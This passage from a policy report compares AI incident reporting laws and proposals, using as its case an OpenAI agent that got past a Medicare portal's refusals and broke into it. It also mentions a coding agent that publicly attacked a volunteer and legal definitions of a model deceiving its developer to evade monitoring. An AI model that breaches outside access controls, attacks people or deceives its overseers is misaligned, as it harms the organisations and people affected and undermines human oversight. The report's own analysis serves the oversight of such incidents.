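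The recommendations on protection and punishment could work against each other. Suppose a company expects a penalty of 1 unit if it reports an intrusion, and a 10% chance that somebody else will discover the intrusion if it doesn't. Silence then has the lower expected penalty unless the penalty for an unreported intrusion is more than 10 units. If protection for prompt reports cuts the penalty for reporting to 0.2 units, the penalty for silence only has to exceed 2 units. Companies also have motives other than avoiding fines, since OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion without any duty to do so. But the agency had failed to notice that intrusion for 83 days, so the chance of discovery by others may often be low, and protecting early reports may do more to encourage reporting than raising penalties.

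Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that AI companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and that their leaders should be criminally liable. Criminal liability might well make executives take more care before an incident, but it could also delay notices afterwards, because a person who could go to prison has a strong reason to ask lawyers to check every sentence. A law could deal with this by punishing concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

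The warning apparently never formally reached one tier, the police. Albanese said in September that the government would consider whether to refer the matter to them, and Marles said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, although government offices had known about the intrusion since September. The government may have had good reasons not to refer the case, since the intrusion was unintentional and OpenAI was cooperating.

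The other recommendations include AI training for agency staff, stronger basic cyber defences and fewer government systems that can be reached from the internet. The last could prevent some intrusions. Officials responsible for national crisis plans must report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover.

Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said AI had cut the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. HeadTopics, which reports the claim, gives no source for the figures, and individual cases probably vary widely around the average. But if even some flaws are now exploited that quickly, an inbox that staff open once a day is too slow for warnings about them, however promptly the developer sends them.

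## AI incident reporting rules: deadlines and routes

Australia is still working out its rule for reporting AI incidents. California and the European Union have rules in force, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report the break-in at the Medicare portal, because most apply only after somebody has been hurt. Reports also go to a government that may have no connection with the victim.

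### The rules side by side

The three state laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
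- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
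- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same four as California's law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) also follows California's law closely, and the two define catastrophic risk identically, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

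The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or medical diagnosis, and for the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk".

| Rule and status | Who reports | What counts | What starts the count | Deadline | Who hears first | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developer | The four kinds above | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | The office may tell the governor, legislature, federal government or state agencies |
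| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developer | Closely follows California | Determining that an incident occurred (December 2025 version) | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The office answers to the superintendent of financial services |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developer | The four kinds above | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general together | Either may tell the governor, legislature, federal government or state agencies |
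| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Becoming aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market regulator of the country where it happened | European Commission, immediately |
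| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force since August 2025 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incidents, as above | Becoming aware, under the code of practice | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office, and national authorities "as appropriate" | No fixed route |

California and Illinois also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

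### When the count starts

The event that starts the count probably matters more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a developer sees signs of an incident and finishes checking them 29 days later, as OpenAI did with the Medicare intrusion. In Illinois, the count starts when the facts support a reasonable belief, so the report would probably be due within the first week. In California, it would be due on day 15 if the first signs amounted to "discovering" the incident.

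The start of New York's deadline is less clear. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the December 2025 version, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If the developer spent 29 days checking, the report could arrive on day 32, which is 17 days later than under California's rule, even though New York's limit is a fifth as long. General Motors had the same freedom with its ignition switch, since its five working days began only when a committee had reached a decision.

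The fines are small relative to the developers' revenue. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and Illinois up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states reserve these fines for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face these fines.

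All three states must let members of the public, as well as developers, report incidents, so an organisation that finds an AI agent in its servers could report it to California directly. The California office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from such a risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An engineer can therefore warn the company's leaders without approval from each manager in between.

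### Two routes in the EU

Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic program built on a general-purpose model, and a wrong answer kills a patient. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the company that sells the program must report the death within 10 days to the market regulator of the country where it happened. The company may send an incomplete first report and add to it later. The regulator must immediately tell the European Commission.

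Article 55 requires the company that made the underlying model to report directly to the AI Office, part of the Commission. The law doesn't specify a number of days, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

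The arrangement resembles the EU's reporting for medicines before 2017, except that here the national and central routes run side by side. The national regulator can inspect the hospital, and the AI Office can see whether the same model is failing in several countries. However, different companies file the two reports, so the seller of the program may not know that the model caused the error, and the model's maker may never hear of the death.

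The AI part of the Digital Omnibus became law well before the disputed cyber portal. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to 2 August 2028. Article 73 binds only the providers of those systems, so its reporting route is effectively on hold. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55, and the central route already works without the national one. A handful of large model developers will therefore be Europe's main source of official AI incident reports until the end of 2027.

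### Washington

The United States has no federal equivalent. Congress has not passed the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give companies seven days to report to the Commerce Department and give the department 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious cases. In October 2026 a White House group stated that reporting incidents is a duty, but no fines enforce it.

The Commerce Department would also need new powers. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the department's export-control bureau and its centre for AI standards are the two bodies there best placed to receive reports, but neither can compel a company to send them. In 2025 the government narrowed the AI centre's work towards standards, innovation and demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks.

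A federal rule might replace the state reports without repealing the state laws. California may accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* describes a similar power in New York. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits. A federal seven-day limit would probably satisfy California, which allows 15 days, but it would be hard to call equivalent to the 72 hours in Illinois. A developer might then report the same event to both the federal government and Illinois.

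### The Medicare incident under each rule

SB 53 was in force on 19 June 2026, when OpenAI's agent broke into the portal, and OpenAI is based in California. If the experimental model was large enough to count as a frontier model, the law applied to it. But the incident doesn't seem to fit any of the four kinds of incident. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody took the model's weights. A cyberattack without human oversight is on the list of catastrophic risks, but it counts only if it causes more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

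Deception is the only trigger that doesn't require harm, and it also fits this case poorly. The definition covers only the developer's own controls, and the published accounts describe an agent that got past the portal's refusals, not one that deceived OpenAI.

The EU's rules would not have applied either, because the agent was not a high-risk product on the European market and the portal was in Australia. Mehta notes that internal tools a company never intends to sell remain largely outside the AI Act. The code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest to applying because it names a type of event, but signatories would still have to decide whether a break-in that exposed only aggregate statistics was serious.

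The table gives the dates that would have applied if each rule had been in force and had covered the break-in. These are the latest possible dates, because OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August.

| Rule | Reportable as it happened? | Latest date for the report | Who would have heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
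| New York, RAISE Act | Probably not | 15 August, or 13 September if the count started after checking | Office in New York's financial regulator |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably not | 15 August | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU, Article 73 | No | 27 August | A national regulator, if the portal had been in the EU |
| EU, Article 55 and code | Probably not | 17 August, under the five-day limit | EU AI Office |
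| Proposed federal act | Depends on its definition | 19 August | US Commerce Department |
| What OpenAI did | Voluntary | 10 September | Services Australia |

Most of these dates are two to four weeks earlier than OpenAI's email, but no Australian office is among the recipients. California may pass a report to its own governor, its legislature, state agencies and the federal government. SB 53 doesn't mention foreign governments or the organisation whose system the model entered. Services Australia would have had to wait for the US federal government to relay the news, with no deadline for doing so. OpenAI's email was late, but it went to the agency that could take the portal offline.

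All these dates also depend on OpenAI noticing the break-in, which took 54 days. The state laws might help by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The Medicare agent was an internal model. A careful assessment would have included checking what such agents had been doing on the open web, but a company that had not checked would have had nothing to summarise.

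A small change to the definition would have made the break-in reportable. Lawmakers could require a report whenever an AI agent gets past another organisation's access controls, just as World Health Organization members must report even a single case of certain diseases. With Illinois's deadline and a duty to tell the victim, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

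### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether criteria of this kind detect the incidents they are meant to detect. They derived eight criteria from AI laws and from older systems in health, finance, cybersecurity and aviation, and applied them in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how certain is that?
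2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the incident goes straight to the top, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors judge the group as a whole.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
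6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems share?

Each incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate their response. "Alert" means that they should share information or offer help, a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere in this report. "Discard" means that no international response is needed.

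| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage; users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised fake images of real people; chatbot users suffered psychological harm; Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news; a network linked to it planted propaganda where AI models would train on it |
| Alert (2) | Researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code |
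| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI role; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage campaign, but less well for harm that builds up in small amounts. Gomez and colleagues report that the fake images and the psychological harm passed the severity test once assessors grouped the cases, though neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the scale they used. The result therefore seems to have rested on the assessors' judgement.

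Discarding the school shooting was consistent with the criteria, because AI did not cause the attack. But OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations, and the warning went no further than the company. A rule that covers only harm caused by AI will miss cases in which an AI company notices a danger that AI did not cause.

Ten incidents are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They also tested their own criteria, not SB 53 or the AI Act, so their conclusions about those laws come mainly from reading the texts. The paper is still useful because it identifies four ways a rule can miss an incident.

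A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon, or discover that the model's weights have leaked, without ever learning what happened next. If the law requires proof of injury, nobody has evidence of both the event and the harm. Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. They quote the definition in SB 53's whistleblower section, where stolen weights also count if they lead to property damage. The definition that governs developers' reports requires death or bodily injury, so the rule excludes more cases than they suggest.

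Judging each incident alone can understate the harm. At the peak, Grok users were producing about 6,700 fake images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but the total is far worse. SB 53 sets its thresholds for "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together, whereas EU banks must combine small failures that share a cause.

An engineer can't easily tell from server records whether a model has breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion are clear but very high. In one of the paper's examples, a breach affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls far below them.

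A reporting deadline needs a start date, which continuous harm lacks. For example, OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that condition itself triggered a report, a report would always be due.

For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues propose a method that banks use for fraud. Regulators and companies agree on a normal rate, and the company reports when the rate rises too far above it. If the tolerance for the ChatGPT figure were 20% above the baseline, a rise from 0.07% to 0.084%, or about 100,000 more people a week, would trigger a report. The method needs common definitions and continuous measurement. OpenAI's figure and a similar one from Anthropic measure different things, so nobody can compare or add them.

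The Medicare break-in would have been handled better under these criteria than under the laws. The third criterion puts a loss of developer control at the top level, but the coding agent that attacked a volunteer was also acting on its own and received only an "alert", so the Medicare agent might have too. Either way, a body outside OpenAI would have heard about the break-in without anyone having to show harm.

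### A clearing house with response groups

A report is useful only if the office that receives it has someone who can act on it. Mehta proposes a government clearing house for this. It would cover only the models that companies use internally, and released products could follow in a second phase. The idea adapts an earlier proposal by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, and works in four steps:

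1. A "finder" sends a structured report. The finder could be a company's own testing team, an outside researcher or a government evaluator. Reports cover dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy or loss of control, security breaches such as model theft, and failures of a model's alignment, such as hidden backdoors.
2. The clearing house ranks the report by severity and checks whether other companies have reported something similar.
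3. It sends the report to one of four expert groups, for cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or model theft and sabotage.
4. The group follows a plan agreed in advance, for example to isolate a network or withdraw access. It refers the most extreme cases to the National Security Council, which advises the president.

Nuclear plants work on the same principle and plan their response before an emergency. The expert groups would be independent of the company that sent the report, and members who work for that company would step aside. The clearing house is also the only place where someone could see that the same trick defeats more than one company's model.

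For the ranking, Mehta proposes a measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do, which multiplies three numbers:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy relative to the most autonomous system, and R is its reach relative to the most widely used system, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05, scores 4 × 10²⁴. If its reach rose to 0.5, its score would be ten times as high.

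The drawback of multiplying is that a model with almost no reach scores close to zero, however capable it is. Mehta therefore sets a minimum R for the most capable models and has the clearing house rescore a model whenever its reach changes. The score also depends heavily on who assigns it. The Medicare agent had no outside users, which suggests a low R, but it could browse the web and so could affect a government server on the other side of the world.

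Nobody has tested the clearing house. Mehta presents it as a voluntary pilot, with exercises planned to validate it, and describes the choice of government bodies as a hypothesis. A voluntary scheme would also miss the companies with the most to hide. The clearing house adds a tier, so it would speed up the response only if the expert groups could act as soon as a report arrived. Otherwise, a company that reported to the clearing house and waited would respond more slowly than one that telephoned the victim.

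### Near misses

No binding AI rule requires developers to report near misses, according to Gomez and colleagues. By contrast, international aviation rules require investigations of near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules treat near misses as data about risk. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

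The case for reporting near misses is that serious AI accidents have been rare so far, so a regulator that waits for them will learn very little. The Medicare break-in was close to a near miss, since the portal held only aggregate statistics.

The main objection to near-miss reporting is the number of reports. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, many of which must have contained something odd. If one run in a million counted as a near miss, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, which one official could read in a year at two hours each. If one run in ten thousand counted, there would be 100,000 reports, enough to occupy 100 officials for a year. A narrow definition, such as an agent getting past an outside organisation's access controls, is therefore probably manageable, but "any unexpected behaviour" would produce too many reports.

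Companies also fear that near-miss reports will be used against them in court, which may make them search their records less carefully. Protecting those who report would help, as Australia's review suggested.

### Short deadlines

The length of New York's deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips. Critics of short deadlines can point to OpenAI's first email about Medicare, which was wrong about credentials even after 29 days of checking. A notice written in three days would presumably contain more mistakes, and a regulator may act on them.

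The state laws handle early, incomplete reports fairly well. Developers in California and Illinois can amend a report later, and both laws prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith. Illinois initially requires only the date, a short plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies. The reasons are the hardest part, because a company may spend most of its 72 hours asking lawyers whether the incident qualifies. Developers could report sooner if they were allowed to settle the legal category afterwards.

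News of AI incidents travels slowly when no law requires reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with self-driving cars between 2014 and 2025. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports. The difference between a 3-day and a 15-day reporting deadline is small compared with that delay.

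### Confidentiality

AI incident reports filed in California and Illinois are exempt from the states' public records laws. Companies are more candid when competitors and lawyers can't read their reports, and a description of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. Before passing a report on, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The exemption would also cover a report about Medicare, so the public would have no way to find out if OpenAI had sent California one.

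The laws partly make up for this with an annual summary of anonymous totals, but it starts only in January 2027 in California and January 2029 in Illinois, which is a long wait for a developer whose models share the weakness. The reports are also of limited use for measuring risk, because they don't show how much people use the models. If AI incidents doubled from 2027 to 2028, models might have become more dangerous, or companies might only have run twice as many agents. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report both collisions and miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues could compare incidents per mile.

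*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended reporting partly so that existing regulators could act on what it revealed, perhaps without new powers over AI. That works only if the emergency office passes the reports on to those regulators, such as the ones that oversee hospitals.

### Who reads the reports

California and Illinois chose emergency agencies to receive AI incident reports, and New York chose its financial regulator. None of these offices was set up to judge whether a model has deceived its developer. The clearing house's expert groups would supply that knowledge, but they don't exist. Emergency agencies do have duty officers who answer at night, which Services Australia's inbox lacked, and they can quickly call the police or a hospital.

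Illinois has gone furthest in funding this work. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency agency, name three people officials can contact, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The money makes it easier to hire people who understand the reports, but officials may come to depend on the companies that provide it.

So far, too few reports are probably a bigger risk than too many. With thresholds this high, an office could go a year without receiving one, and its staff would have no practice when a serious report arrived. Nuclear regulators avoid this with drills and a lowest emergency class that covers minor events. A near-miss rule would similarly let an AI office's staff learn what ordinary reports look like before they had to recognise a serious one.
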